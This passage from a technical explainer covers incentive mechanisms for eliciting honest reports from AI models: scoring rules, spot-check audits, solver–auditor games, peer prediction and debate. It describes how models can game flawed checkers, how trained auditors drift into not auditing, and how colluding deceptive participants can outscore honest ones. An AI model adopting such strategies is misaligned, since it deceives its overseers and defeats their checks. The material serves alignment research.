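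**A biased checker.** A scoring rule rewards a model for predicting the checker's verdict, which matches the truth only if the checker is right. Suppose the checker accepts every correct solution and 20% of wrong ones. A model that is 70% sure of its solution expects it to pass with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, so reporting 0.76 maximizes its expected score. Under a penalty of 3 for wrong answers, which should make the model answer only when it is at least 75% sure, it would start answering when it is about 69% sure.

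If the designer knows the checker's error rates and they are the same for every answer, it can convert 0.76 back to 0.7. It can't do this if the checker favours certain wrong answers, such as confidently written ones. The model then does best by choosing the answer most likely to pass, even if another is more likely to be true. Kalai and colleagues point out that language models grade answers in several popular benchmarks, including four of the ten they examined, and may sometimes accept a wrong bluff.

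**A report that influences the event.** The classical theory assumes that forecasters cannot affect what they predict. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points to a 1956 paper by McCarthy that makes this assumption explicit. Suppose a model publishes the probability *q* that a fundraising campaign will reach its target, and a high forecast attracts donors, so that the true probability is 0.3 + 0.5*q*. The only accurate forecast is 0.6, which makes the true probability 0.6. Under the squared-error rule, that forecast earns 0.76 on average. A forecast of 1 raises the probability to 0.8 and earns 0.80, so the model scores higher by claiming certainty.

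*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that for yes-or-no events, if the forecast's influence is limited, a designer can choose a rule that makes the best report as close to accurate as desired. It also proves that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) finds that strictly proper rules can reward forecasters for manipulating events, and constructs a simple class of rules for yes-or-no predictions that does not.

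**A reward that depends on other reports.** Even when the designer scores each report separately, the training algorithm can make its reward depend on other reports. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, generates several responses to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the spread of rewards in the group. Subtracting the average is harmless because it preserves the order of the responses' expected rewards, but dividing by the spread can change that order.

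Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.8, and the group contains two responses, one stating 0.8 and the other 0.9. Under the squared-error rule, the honest response earns 0.84 on average and the other earns 0.83. After GRPO's adjustment, the higher-scoring response gets +1 and the other gets −1, however small the difference. The response stating 0.9 scores higher whenever the event happens, which is 80% of the time, so it averages +0.6 and the honest response averages −0.6.

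In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found the same bias in training. They rewarded Qwen3-4B with the logarithmic score for predicting whether disabling a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. Standard GRPO gave a calibration error of 0.292 and an accuracy of 67%. Without the division by the spread, the error was 0.036 and accuracy was 68%. In a simpler simulation with known probabilities, standard GRPO pushed forecasts to the lowest value allowed when the true probability was below one half, and to the highest when it was above. Tan and colleagues left the division out of their own training.

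## Spot checks and trained auditors

The proof for scoring rules assumes that the designer checks every report, which may be too expensive if each check takes an expert several hours. A designer who can afford only some checks can still make honesty a dominant strategy by waiting until participants have submitted their reports and then choosing at random which ones to check.

In the simplest version, the designer checks each report with probability *p* and rewards it according to what the check shows. Every unchecked report earns the same flat fee. Let *D* be how much more an honest report earns than a dishonest one, on average, when the designer checks it. Let *g* be what the participant gains from dishonesty, such as influence over the result or saved effort. Honesty is the better choice if

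*p* × *D* > *g*,

so the check rate must be higher than *g*/*D*.

Suppose a grader has to say whether a solution is right. Reading it carefully takes effort equivalent to 0.1 units of reward and gives the right answer 90% of the time. Judging by the writing style takes no effort and gives the right answer 60% of the time. If a correct vote on a checked solution earns 1 unit, careful reading earns 0.3 more per check on average, so the designer must check more than one solution in three to make up for the effort. If 20% of solutions are checked, careful reading is worth 0.18 − 0.10 = 0.08 and judging by style is worth 0.12. If 50% are checked, the figures are 0.35 and 0.30. The flat fee adds the same amount to both, so it doesn't affect which is better.

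The other graders' votes do not affect the calculation, so when the check rate is above one in three, careful and honest grading is strictly dominant and the only equilibrium. Raising the reward for a correct vote from 1 to 10 lowers the required rate to one in thirty, but rare checks with large rewards make the training signal noisier.

### Scoring the unchecked reports

A flat fee makes no use of the unchecked reports. The designer could instead compare them with each other, for example by paying 1 to any grader whose vote matches another's. This is a simple form of *peer prediction*, which rewards graders based on how their reports relate statistically to other reports. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove that using this extra information often requires more checks than paying a flat fee.

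In the grading example, suppose that two graders judge style in exactly the same way, while careful readers make independent mistakes. The chance that their votes match is then:

| | Other grader reads carefully | Other grader judges by style |
|---|---|---|
| **Reads carefully** | 82% | 58% |
| **Judges by style** | 58% | 100% |

If both judge by style, their votes always match. A grader that switched to careful reading would gain 0.3 on each checked solution, but it would lose 0.42 on each unchecked one and spend 0.1 on effort. The switch pays only if

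0.3*p* > 0.42(1 − *p*) + 0.1,

which requires a check rate above 72%.

The designer might accept the bad equilibrium as long as the honest one pays both graders more. That still requires spot-checking 58% of solutions, because two careful readers agree on only 82% of the unchecked ones. The flat fee requires checking only 33% and gives a stronger guarantee.

Gao and colleagues prove that making honesty the most rewarding equilibrium for everyone with peer prediction takes at least as many checks as making it dominant with a flat fee. The proof covers every peer-prediction method they knew of that works without advance knowledge of how participants' signals are distributed. They explain that peer comparison can only motivate participants as a group. When the whole group makes no effort, the comparison rewards each member for doing the same, and the checks have to overcome that reward.

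The result depends on a signal that participants share and can observe with little effort. In the simplest model, observing this signal takes no effort, and the signal looks the same to everyone and is unrelated to the quality of the work. *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2020), a summary of the same researchers' later journal article, gives the example of students grading essays. Without reading an essay properly, they can see its length, its spelling mistakes and whether it has references, and they could arrive at similar grades by combining several such features. Language models may also share such cues, especially if they learned from similar text.

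Earlier work had designed schemes in which honesty pays everyone at least as well as any other equilibrium, but it assumed that each participant has only one signal about each item. Gao and colleagues show why this guarantee fails when participants also have a second signal that takes less effort to obtain. A scheme based only on reports cannot distinguish between the two signals. If it pays more for signals with one statistical pattern than another, the second signal might have the better-paid pattern. Even if the patterns are identical, the second signal is more attractive because it saves effort.

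Peer comparison can still be useful when checks are very scarce. At a 10% check rate, the grader in the example has no reason to read carefully under a flat fee. Under peer comparison, careful reading is an equilibrium, because a grader whose partner reads carefully loses more by judging on style than it saves in effort. But judging on style is also an equilibrium, and it gives graders a higher payoff.

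Gao and colleagues also describe a 2015 proposal by de Alfaro and others that combines the two methods. It arranges the participants in layers. Trusted checkers assess the top layer, and each lower layer earns rewards for agreeing with the one above. Once checks make the top layer honest, the next layer's best strategy is to match its honest reports, and so on down. In the grading example, a grader compared with a careful reader gains 0.82 − 0.58 = 0.24 from reading carefully, which is more than the 0.1 it costs. Honest reporting is then the only equilibrium, but the participants must know which layer they are in.

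### When the number of checks is fixed

A designer may be able to make only a fixed number of checks, rather than check reports at a fixed rate. As more participants lie, those checks may have to cover more suspicious reports, so each liar is less likely to be caught. Each participant's best choice then depends on what the others do.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study this problem for claims such as benefit applications. Each participant belongs to a category and claims to belong to one, and higher categories receive larger payments. The designer audits claims to category *k* with probability *pₖ* and fines anyone it catches lying. A false claim to category *k* is therefore worth

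pay(*k*) − *pₖ* × fine(*k*).

In their example with two categories, a low claim pays 1, a high claim pays 2, and the fine for a false high claim is 4. Lying gains 1, so an audit rate above 1/4 makes honesty the only equilibrium.

Now suppose there are 1,000 participants, half of them truly in the high category, and the designer can afford 200 audits:

- If everyone is honest, there are 500 high claims and the designer audits 40% of them. A lie is worth 2 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.4, which is less than the 1 that an honest low claim earns.
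- If everyone claims to be high, the designer audits only 20% of the claims. A lie is worth 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 1.2, which is more than 1.

Both patterns are equilibria. Das and colleagues prove that with at most 250 audits, enough for a quarter of the participants, no policy can prevent the second pattern, even if the designer sets the audit rates after seeing how many claims of each kind came in.

Das and colleagues address this by assuming that participants settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the designer, and looking for the audit rates that do best under that assumption. There may be no best rate. In the two-category example, if each audit costs 1, the designer's payoff per participant approaches 1.875 as the rate falls towards 1/4. At exactly 1/4, low participants are indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and if they all lie, the payoff drops to 0.25, so the designer does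 better with a rate slightly above 1/4. Their algorithm gets as close to the best achievable payoff as the designer wants, in time that grows with the square of the number of categories.

The best policy under this approach does not always make everyone honest. In one simulation, when most participants belonged to the highest category, letting everyone claim it was cheaper than paying for the audits that would deter lying. A designer who needs accurate labels would have to count each false label as a large loss. The analysis also assumes that audits always reveal lies and that the population is so large that no single participant affects the totals.

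### When the auditor is also learning

Das and colleagues assume that the designer commits to its audit rates and follows them. This assumption fails if the auditor is a model in training, because it may learn from its rewards to stop auditing.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game between a *solver*, which answers a question, and an *auditor*, which decides whether to send the answer for a full review. In the basic version, reviews are always accurate. The solver gives a good answer with probability *a*, and the auditor requests a review with probability *p*.

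The solver earns *r_A* unless an audit catches it giving a bad answer, in which case it earns the lower amount *r_M*. It also gets an extra gain Ω from a bad answer, for example because ordinary training favours plausible guesses over admitting ignorance. A good answer is therefore better for the solver if

*p*(*r_A* − *r_M*) > Ω.

This is the same condition as for spot checks, except that the auditor's policy now determines *p*.

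The auditor earns *r_catch* for auditing a bad answer and loses *r_fp* for auditing a good one, which is a false alarm. Every audit also costs it *r_audit*. It earns nothing if it doesn't audit. Auditing is worthwhile if

(1 − *a*)*r_catch* − *a* × *r_fp* − *r_audit* > 0.

Suppose *r_A* is 1, *r_M* is −1, Ω is 0.5, *r_catch* is 1, *r_audit* is 0.2 and *r_fp* is 0.6. The payoffs are:

| | Auditor audits | Auditor doesn't audit |
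|---|---|---|
| **Good answer** | solver 1, auditor −0.8 | solver 1, auditor 0 |
| **Bad answer** | solver −0.5, auditor 0.8 | solver 1.5, auditor 0 |

In every cell, either the solver or the auditor would gain by changing its choice. If the solver always gives good answers, the auditor does better by not auditing. The solver then does better by giving bad answers, which makes auditing worthwhile again, and regular audits lead the solver back to good answers.

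The only equilibrium is therefore one in which both choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent:

- *p* = Ω/(*r_A* − *r_M*) = 0.5/2 = 25%
- *a* = (*r_catch* − *r_audit*)/(*r_catch* + *r_fp*) = 0.8/1.6 = 50%

The scheme's unique equilibrium doesn't help the designer, because half of the answers in it are bad and three-quarters of those escape an audit.

Harsher punishment lets more bad answers go undetected. If *r_M* falls from −1 to −3, the audit rate drops to 12.5%, because fewer audits are enough to deter the solver. The share of good answers stays at 50%, since it depends only on the auditor's rewards, so undetected bad answers rise from 37.5% of all answers to about 44%. In the model of Das and colleagues, by contrast, a larger fine can only help, because the designer has committed to an audit policy.

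To get good answers 90% of the time, the designer has to make auditing worthwhile even when only one answer in ten is bad. If the other rewards stay the same, *r_fp* must be about −0.11, which means rewarding the auditor 0.11 for each false alarm. If *r_fp* reached −0.2, that reward would cover the full cost of an audit, and the auditor would never have a reason to stop auditing. The designer could instead leave the false-alarm penalty at 0.6 and raise the reward for a catch from 1 to 7.4. For 99% good answers, the reward for a catch would have to be 79.4.

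### Changing the rewards during training

Agarwal and colleagues most want good answers with no audits, but this outcome is not an equilibrium as long as the solver gains anything from bad answers. They also note that policies that start near the mixed equilibrium generally do not converge to it, a problem in the theory of learning in games. But models in training adjust gradually and do not jump to their best responses, so a designer who keeps changing the rewards might hold both models near the desired outcome, even though they would drift away under any fixed rewards.

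To test this, they trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open coding model. The solver either wrote a Python program or abstained. The auditor saw the program and either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or abstained. A controller chose from eight sets of rewards, such as one that rewarded abstaining more and one that punished missed bugs more heavily. It held the chosen set fixed while each model took 75 training steps, then scored the results on other problems, giving 1 for a correct program that the auditor left alone, 0.5 for a caught bug, 0.1 for an abstention, and −1 for a missed bug. The controller repeated this 80 times, choosing reward sets by *Thompson sampling*, which favours options that have done well but keeps trying those with uncertain results.

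There were three baselines. One used a default set of rewards throughout, another rewarded both models only for being right, and the third trained the solver alone for the same total number of steps. The table shows the share of 200 held-out problems, with eight attempts at each, on which the solver submitted a wrong program:

| Training | Wrong programs |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Changing rewards | 28.6% |
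| Fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Fixed right-or-wrong rewards | 60.8% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |

Changing the rewards gave a rate 52% lower than the best baseline. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming-contest tasks, the share of wrong programs fell from 84.0% with right-or-wrong rewards to 56.75% with the changed rewards, a relative reduction of 32%.

Much of the improvement came from abstaining. A solver that never answers makes no mistakes, and a solver trained alone with a reward of 0.1 for abstaining learned to abstain on 97.5% of the validation problems and all 400 LiveCodeBench problems. The solver with changing rewards was more selective. When the researchers forced it to answer the validation problems it had skipped, it failed on 86% of them, compared with 58% when forced to answer every problem. On LiveCodeBench, it solved fewer problems than the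 solver with right-or-wrong rewards, and it abstained so often that it scored below the untrained model by the researchers' own table of values.

The run with default rewards showed the failure the model predicts. Partway through training, the auditor was abstaining 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to correct programs becoming so common that auditing was unrewarding. But about 60% of the held-out results were still wrong programs, so another cause is possible. The default rewards deducted 2 for an invalid test and nothing for staying silent about a bug, which may have made silence the safer choice for a weak auditor.

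It is also unclear how much the controller's choices mattered. Over the 80 rounds, it used the eight reward sets about equally often, between 8 and 11 times each, and its final estimates of their values were almost the same. No baseline rotated the rewards at random, so the benefit may come from variety in the rewards rather than from choosing them well. Each method had only one training run.

### Random review behind the auditor

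Agarwal and colleagues propose a scheme that combines a trained auditor with random checks. The auditor flags suspected mistakes, and a judge, such as a human or a debate between models, reviews every flagged answer. The judge also reviews each unflagged answer with a fixed probability ρ. If a random review exposes a mistake that the auditor missed, both the solver and the auditor lose reward, so the auditor cannot gain by staying silent.

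The value of ρ needed to keep the solver honest can be worked out from the same payoffs. Suppose the gap between *r_A* and *r_M* is still 2, the gain from a bad answer is still 0.5, and the judge condemns 90% of bad answers but also 10% of good ones. If the auditor never flags anything, the judge sees good and bad answers equally often. The solver then prefers good answers if

2 × ρ × (0.9 − 0.1) > 0.5,

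so ρ must be above 31%.

The worst auditor would flag every good answer and no bad ones. The condition is then 2 × (0.9ρ − 0.1) > 0.5, which requires a rate above 39%. Above that rate, giving good answers is a dominant strategy for the solver in this example, whatever the auditor does. A larger gap between the rewards lowers the threshold, but with this judge it cannot fall below 11%, because under the worst auditor every good answer still has a 10% chance of being wrongly punished.

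This calculation assumes that the judge is equally accurate on all answers. Agarwal and colleagues warn that its accuracy on flagged answers may differ from its overall accuracy, and that both can change as the models adapt. Reviewing more often does little to deter the mistakes that a biased judge tends to miss.

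## Paying raters by comparison when nothing can be checked

Spot checks work only if someone can eventually establish the right answer. Sometimes nobody can, or doing so is too expensive, as when a model judges whether a long research plan is sound. The designer then has only the raters' reports, and must base pay on how those reports relate to each other. Peer prediction, which earlier supplemented spot checks, has to replace them here.

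### Paying for agreement

The simplest scheme pays a rater 1 if its label matches another rater's and 0 if not. Suppose two raters label solutions "pass" or "fail", and their private signals have these joint probabilities:

| | Rater 2 sees "pass" | Rater 2 sees "fail" |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1 sees "pass"** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Rater 1 sees "fail"** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Two honest raters match 80% of the time. If one sees "fail", the other has also seen "fail" with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so honesty is the best response to honesty. But always saying "pass" is also an equilibrium, because neither rater can gain by switching alone. Two raters that do this match every time and earn 1 instead of 0.8, without reading any solutions.

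If mistakes are rare, honesty may not be an equilibrium when raters are rewarded for agreeing. For example, suppose two raters both see no mistake with probability 0.75, both see one with probability 0.05, and each is the only one to see it with probability 0.1. A rater that sees a mistake then knows that the other saw it only a third of the time, so it does better to say "pass". Always saying "pass" matches an honest rater 85% of the time, while reporting honestly matches only 80% of the time. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, give the condition that agreement rewards need: whatever a rater sees, the other rater must be more likely to have seen the same thing than any other single thing. Panels that look for rare mistakes will often violate it.

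### Subtracting agreement by chance

*Correlated agreement*, a scheme from 2016, removes the reward for constant reports by using more than one task:

1. Both raters label several tasks. The designer picks one as the bonus task and another as the penalty task.
2. Rater 1 earns 1 if the two labels on the bonus task match.
3. Rater 1 loses 1 if its label on the bonus task matches rater 2's label on the penalty task.

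The two tasks are unrelated, so the second kind of match happens only by chance. Two raters that always say "pass" match both times and earn 0. Two honest raters earn 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 on average in the first example and 0.055 in the example with rare mistakes, where honesty is again an equilibrium. With more than two labels, the designer must first know or estimate which pairs of labels occur together more often on the same task than on different tasks, and then count each such pair as a match.

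A short formula covers every strategy with two labels. Let *a* be the probability that a rater turns a "pass" into a "fail", *b* the probability that it turns a "fail" into a "pass", and *h* = 1 − *a* − *b*. Honesty gives *h* = 1, constant or random reports give 0, and swapping the two labels every time gives −1. Rater 1's average score is

2 × (0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1) × *h₁h₂* = 0.3*h₁h₂*.

Honesty is therefore a good response for rater 1 when rater 2 is honest, but it isn't dominant. If rater 2 swaps its labels, rater 1 earns −0.3 by being honest and 0.3 by swapping too.

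*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) uses a score of this type to decide which web pages an AI search tool should draw on. For each page, a language model writes a draft answer from the other pages and splits it into claims. The method then checks whether the page supports, contradicts or ignores each claim. The page earns credit for agreeing with other pages on the same claim and loses credit for agreeing across different claims. Only pages that score above a threshold contribute to the final summary. Authors can't choose the claims their pages are scored on, because the claims come from other people's pages. The guarantee of honesty assumes that the other pages are informative on average, which in the notation above means that their *h* is positive.

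### The determinant scheme

A scheme that the computer scientist Yuqing Kong published in 2020 drops that assumption. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, restate it for two labels:

1. Each rater labels at least four tasks, which the designer splits into two halves.
2. For each half and each pair of raters, the designer fills in a *co-report matrix*. Its four cells count the tasks on which the pair reported (pass, pass), (pass, fail), (fail, pass) and (fail, fail).
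3. The designer calculates the determinant of each matrix, which is the count of (pass, pass) times the count of (fail, fail), minus the product of the other two counts.
4. Rater *i* earns the product of the two determinants, added up over all the other raters *j*:

*payᵢ* = Σ det(*M*₁) × det(*M*₂).

If two raters agree that one task in a half is a "pass" and the other is a "fail", the determinant is 1 × 1 − 0 × 0 = 1. If either rater gives both tasks the same label, the determinant is 0. A half with a single task would always give 0, so the scheme needs two tasks in each half, or four in total.

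With *m* tasks in a half, the average determinant is *m*(*m* − 1) times the determinant of the joint probabilities. In the first example, the joint probabilities have determinant 0.16 − 0.01 = 0.15, so a half with two tasks has an average determinant of 0.30. The halves are independent, so each rater in an honest pair earns 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 on average.

A rater that flips each label with probability *q* has *h* = 1 − 2*q*. Both determinants shrink by that factor, so its pay shrinks by the square:

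| Flip probability *q* | Average determinant | Average pay | Share of honest pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (honest) | 0.30 | 0.0900 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.30 | 0.0900 | 100% |

For any pair of strategies, the average pay is 0.09*h₁*²*h₂*². Since *h₁*² is never more than 1, no strategy earns rater 1 more than honesty, even if rater 2 swaps its labels. The squaring therefore makes truth a dominant strategy, but it also gives a rater who always swaps its labels the same pay as an honest one.

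The result assumes that signals are independent across tasks and come from the same distribution. The two raters' signals must also be related, or else every strategy earns 0, and each rater must use one strategy for all the tasks. If both raters instead ignore the solutions and say "pass" on odd-numbered tasks and "fail" on even-numbered ones, and each half of the tasks contains one of each kind, both determinants are always 1. Each rater then earns 1, about eleven times the honest pay. An honest rater paired with one that alternates earns 0 on average. Shuffling the tasks separately for each rater prevents the alternating strategy from working, but raters could still coordinate on a feature of the solutions themselves.

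### The equilibria that remain

With three raters, each is paid for its comparison with each of the other two. If at least one of the others has a nonzero *h*, a rater's best choices are to be honest or to swap. All eight combinations of honest and swapping raters are therefore equilibria, and they all pay 0.18. In four of them at least two raters swap, so the majority verdict is usually the opposite of what most raters saw.

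The scheme also has equilibria in which nobody conveys any information. If the other two raters always say "pass", the third earns 0 whatever it does, so it has no reason not to say "pass" too. So although truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, the Nash equilibrium is not unique.

No other payment rule can remove the swapped equilibrium if it uses only the reports and has to work without knowledge of the probabilities:

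1. Picture two sets of tasks, A and B, that are identical except that whatever raters see as "pass" in A, they see as "fail" in B. The designer doesn't know which set the raters have, so honesty must be an equilibrium in both.
2. If every rater swaps its labels in A, the reports are exactly what honest raters would submit in B.
3. Each rater in A then faces the same choice as an honest rater in B, whose best report is the honest one. In A, that report is the swapped one, so swapping is an equilibrium.

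In the first example, swapping the labels leaves the table of probabilities unchanged, so A and B are the same set, and even a designer who knows the probabilities can't remove the swapped equilibrium. But if the designer knows that most solutions are correct, they can notice a panel that fails most of them. Yuqing Kong, Katrina Ligett and Grant Schoenebeck have studied how to use such knowledge to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium when there are two labels.

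Equilibria in which every rater always gives the same report are easier to eliminate. Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings, who worked on collecting honest customer feedback, studied payments that compare each report with several others at once. One such payment works as follows for four raters, each right 90% of the time, when half of the solutions are correct. If the other three raters split two to one, a rater earns 4 for siding with their majority. If the other three are unanimous, it earns 1 for disagreeing. Otherwise it earns nothing. When the others are honest, a rater that sees "pass" averages 0.96 by saying so and 0.85 by saying "fail", so honesty is still an equilibrium. Having all four always say "pass" is no longer an equilibrium, because a lone dissenter would earn 1 instead of 0. But the payment creates a new bad equilibrium in which three raters always say "pass" and the fourth always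 says "fail". The three earn 4 each and the dissenter earns 1, all more than the 0.96 they would average if everyone were honest.

Jurca and Faltings also looked at using trusted reports to eliminate lying equilibria. Suppose the designer knows that one rater is honest and compares everyone else with that rater by correlated agreement. The trusted rater's *h* is 1, so each of the others earns 0.3 times their own *h* on average, which is 0.3 for honesty, 0 for constant reports and −0.3 for swapping. Honesty is strictly dominant and the only equilibrium, so the scheme meets both targets. The trusted rater may make mistakes, as long as its signals are positively related to the others'.

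### When training reshapes the reward

All these guarantees concern the average payment, but training often transforms a reward before using it. It may cut off extreme values, give a bonus only above a threshold, or use only the ranking of the scores.

In the first example, with four tasks, an honest pair's determinant payment is 1 in about 10.3% of rounds, −1 in about 1.3%, and 0 in the rest. (The average payment is never negative, but a single payment can be, contrary to what Chen and colleagues say.) A rater who gives the same report on every task always earns 0. If a developer multiplied negative rewards by ten as a deterrent, honest reporting would earn 0.103 − 0.128 = −0.025 on average, which is less than a rater would earn by always saying "pass".

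Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a stronger requirement, *stochastically dominant truthfulness*. When the other raters are honest, an honest rater must be at least as likely to reach any given score as a rater using any other strategy. Honesty is then the best response under any transformation of the scores that never ranks a lower score above a higher one. They argue that no existing scheme meets this requirement without strong assumptions about the signals.

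A lottery can repair any scheme whose scores have a fixed minimum and maximum. In the example, a score *S* between −1 and 1 becomes a chance of (*S* + 1)/2 to win a reward of 1. Honest reports win 54.5% of the time and constant reports win 50%. Only two rewards are possible, so no increasing transformation of the reward can make constant reports better than honest ones. The lottery adds noise, because a whole round of labels ends in a single win or loss. For plain agreement over 100 tasks, it makes the reward ten times less sensitive to effort, relative to the reward's random variation. Splitting the tasks into groups and running a separate lottery for each recovers some of that sensitivity.

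Zhang and colleagues also designed a scheme for two labels that needs no lottery, called *enforced agreement*. The designer fixes in advance how many tasks should get each label. If a rater says "pass" too often, the designer changes randomly chosen passes to "fail" until the quota is met, then pays for plain agreement. A rater that says "pass" on all ten tasks when the quota is five gets five random fails and matches an honest rater about half the time. In simulations based on real labelling data, the scheme was the most sensitive of those that met the requirement for two labels, except when the two labels were almost equally common. It still has the constant equilibrium, because if the other rater always says "pass" and the quota is five out of ten, every strategy matches on exactly five tasks.

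Even the stronger requirement doesn't cover rewards based on rank, as Zhang and colleagues point out, because a rater may raise its chance of finishing ahead of the others without raising its own score. Rankings are common in AI training. Qiu and colleagues, for example, trained their model on pairs made of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The requirement also doesn't cover GRPO's division of rewards by their spread within the group, because that spread depends on the other responses.

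### Starting close to the truth

Language models already attach a meaning to the words "correct" and "incorrect", so an accidental swap of labels is less likely than the theory alone suggests. Chen and colleagues use this in their method. One model answers questions, and three others judge whether each answer is correct. The determinant scheme rewards the judges over batches of eight questions. Over ten rounds, an algorithm makes each judge's better-rewarded reports more probable without changing the model's weights, and the majority vote becomes the verdict.

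Their theory of learning considers only policies within a fixed distance of a truthful one, so the claim that the judges converge to a "unique" equilibrium applies only within that region. If the distance is small enough, the region excludes swapped labels and constant reports. The proof also has gaps. It relies on a strict version of a condition that Chen and colleagues establish only in a weaker form. It also assumes that a judge's expected reward, as a function of its policy, curves downwards near the truth, but the determinant payment depends on the square of *h* and so curves upwards.

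The three judges were ordinary models with about 7 billion parameters each. The table shows how often the final answer was right on four sets of exam questions, compared with the best of four other ways of choosing answers:

| Questions | Best other method | Determinant scheme |
|---|---|---|
| School science, easy | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| School science, hard | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| Many subjects (MMLU) | 60.0% | 70.7% |
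| Graduate science (GPQA) | 18.1% | 22.5% |

The judges had no reason to lie at the start, so these gains are not evidence that the scheme makes dishonest models honest. If a judge's first opinion is its signal, an honest judge would have kept that opinion, but one judge's accuracy on MMLU rose from 42.4% to 69.0%. The updates probably worked by moving the judges towards one another's answers, which helps when their mistakes differ. On the graduate questions, which have four options each, accuracy was still below the 25% expected from random guessing.

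### Comparing whole texts

Co-report matrices need a short list of labels. The expert model of Qiu and colleagues can score free-form answers instead. The score for answer *s* is

log Pr(*t* given *s*) − log Pr(*t*),

where *t* is another participant's answer and the expert supplies both probabilities. If seeing *s* raises the probability of *t* from 0.1 to 0.3, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. If a misleading answer lowers it to 0.05, the score is about −0.7.

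The method worked best with small experts. The table shows the correlation between the score and whether the answer was actually correct, for participants with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. The last column is for a model of the same size that simply judged the answers:

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
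| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert can't work out the answer, so its predictions depend more on the answer it is shown, and a deceptive answer does more damage. They attribute the low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no fact. That mismatch may explain why the correlations are small, but not why two of them are negative. Averaged by subject, the correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They suggest choosing an expert by testing candidates on a few tasks with known answers, so the method still needs some tasks that can be checked.

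The paper's theorems don't cover participants that deceive together, but it reports a small test of this with four copies of one model. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers outscored honest ones as soon as two of the four participants were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were.

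Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, ask a language model the simpler question of whether two texts come from the same source. The score is the share of genuine pairs the model recognises, plus the share of mismatched pairs it rejects, minus 1. If it recognises 80% and rejects 70%, the score is 0.5. Like correlated agreement, the score rewards similarity on the same task and subtracts similarity across different tasks.

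The researchers tested the information score on translations, summaries and reviews of scientific papers, using about 30 prompts per dataset to produce faithful, restyled, manipulated and lazy versions. They measured how often a pair of faithful texts scored higher than a pair with one manipulated or lazy text, where 0.5 is chance. The information score averaged 0.73 over ten datasets. The same model reached 0.66 when it compared the texts' quality directly, even though it could see the source. When the researchers disguised summaries of Reddit posts with odd capital letters, padding or inserted patterns, the information score stayed between 0.71 and 0.76, while the direct quality comparison fell to between 0.54 and 0.67.

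The score relies on a guarantee that a rater can't increase the information its report has in common with others' reports by distorting its own signal. This guarantee doesn't cover a text that adds as many details from the source as possible, useful or not, and the researchers didn't test that attack.

### Shared errors

Peer prediction rewards raters for reporting their signals, whether or not the signals are right. The probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 could describe two careful graders, each right about 89% of the time, or two graders that share a misconception and notice only features unrelated to correctness. Every scheme above pays both pairs the same.

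Robertson and Koyejo say that their score measures information shared with other raters, not correctness. When they scored reviews of scientific papers, for example, those that misrepresented the results got 0.893, almost as high as faithful reviews at 0.901 and higher than reviews by real reviewers at 0.818.

Chen and colleagues assume that the judges' signals are independent given the truth, and justify this by running each judge separately. But models trained on similar data can still make the same mistakes when run separately, and copies of one model may go wrong together in other ways too.

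The dominance result also fails, like the earlier guarantees for peer comparison, when raters can choose which signal to look at. Take the spot-check example again, in which graders either read solutions carefully or judged them by writing style. If half of the solutions are correct, the determinant scheme with four tasks pays each rater, on average:

| | Other rater reads carefully | Other rater judges by style |
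|---|---|---|
| **Reads carefully** | 0.102 | 0.006 |
| **Judges by style** | 0.006 | 0.250 |

Every rater in this table truthfully reports what it noticed. Both careful reading and judging by style are equilibria, but judging by style pays about two and a half times as much and takes no effort. If the others judge by style, a rater that reads carefully and finds their mistakes earns almost nothing.

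## Debate and prover–verifier games

Unlike peer comparison, debate rewards a model for exposing another model's mistake. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two models answer the same question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge then picks the winner. The winner earns 1 and the loser 0, which makes the game strategically equivalent to a *zero-sum* game, where one side gains exactly what the other loses.

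The judge can be much weaker than the debaters. Suppose the question is how many primes there are from 1 to 16. The answer is 6, but Alice claims 7. The judge can tell whether a single small number is prime but cannot count them all.

1. Alice has to say how her seven primes divide between the two halves. She says four in 1–8 and three in 9–16.
2. Bob points to 9–16, which has only two, 11 and 13.
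3. Alice says that 9–12 has one and 13–16 has two. Bob points to 13–16.
4. Alice says that 13–14 has one and 15–16 has one. Bob points to 15–16.
5. Alice has to name a prime there and says 15. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

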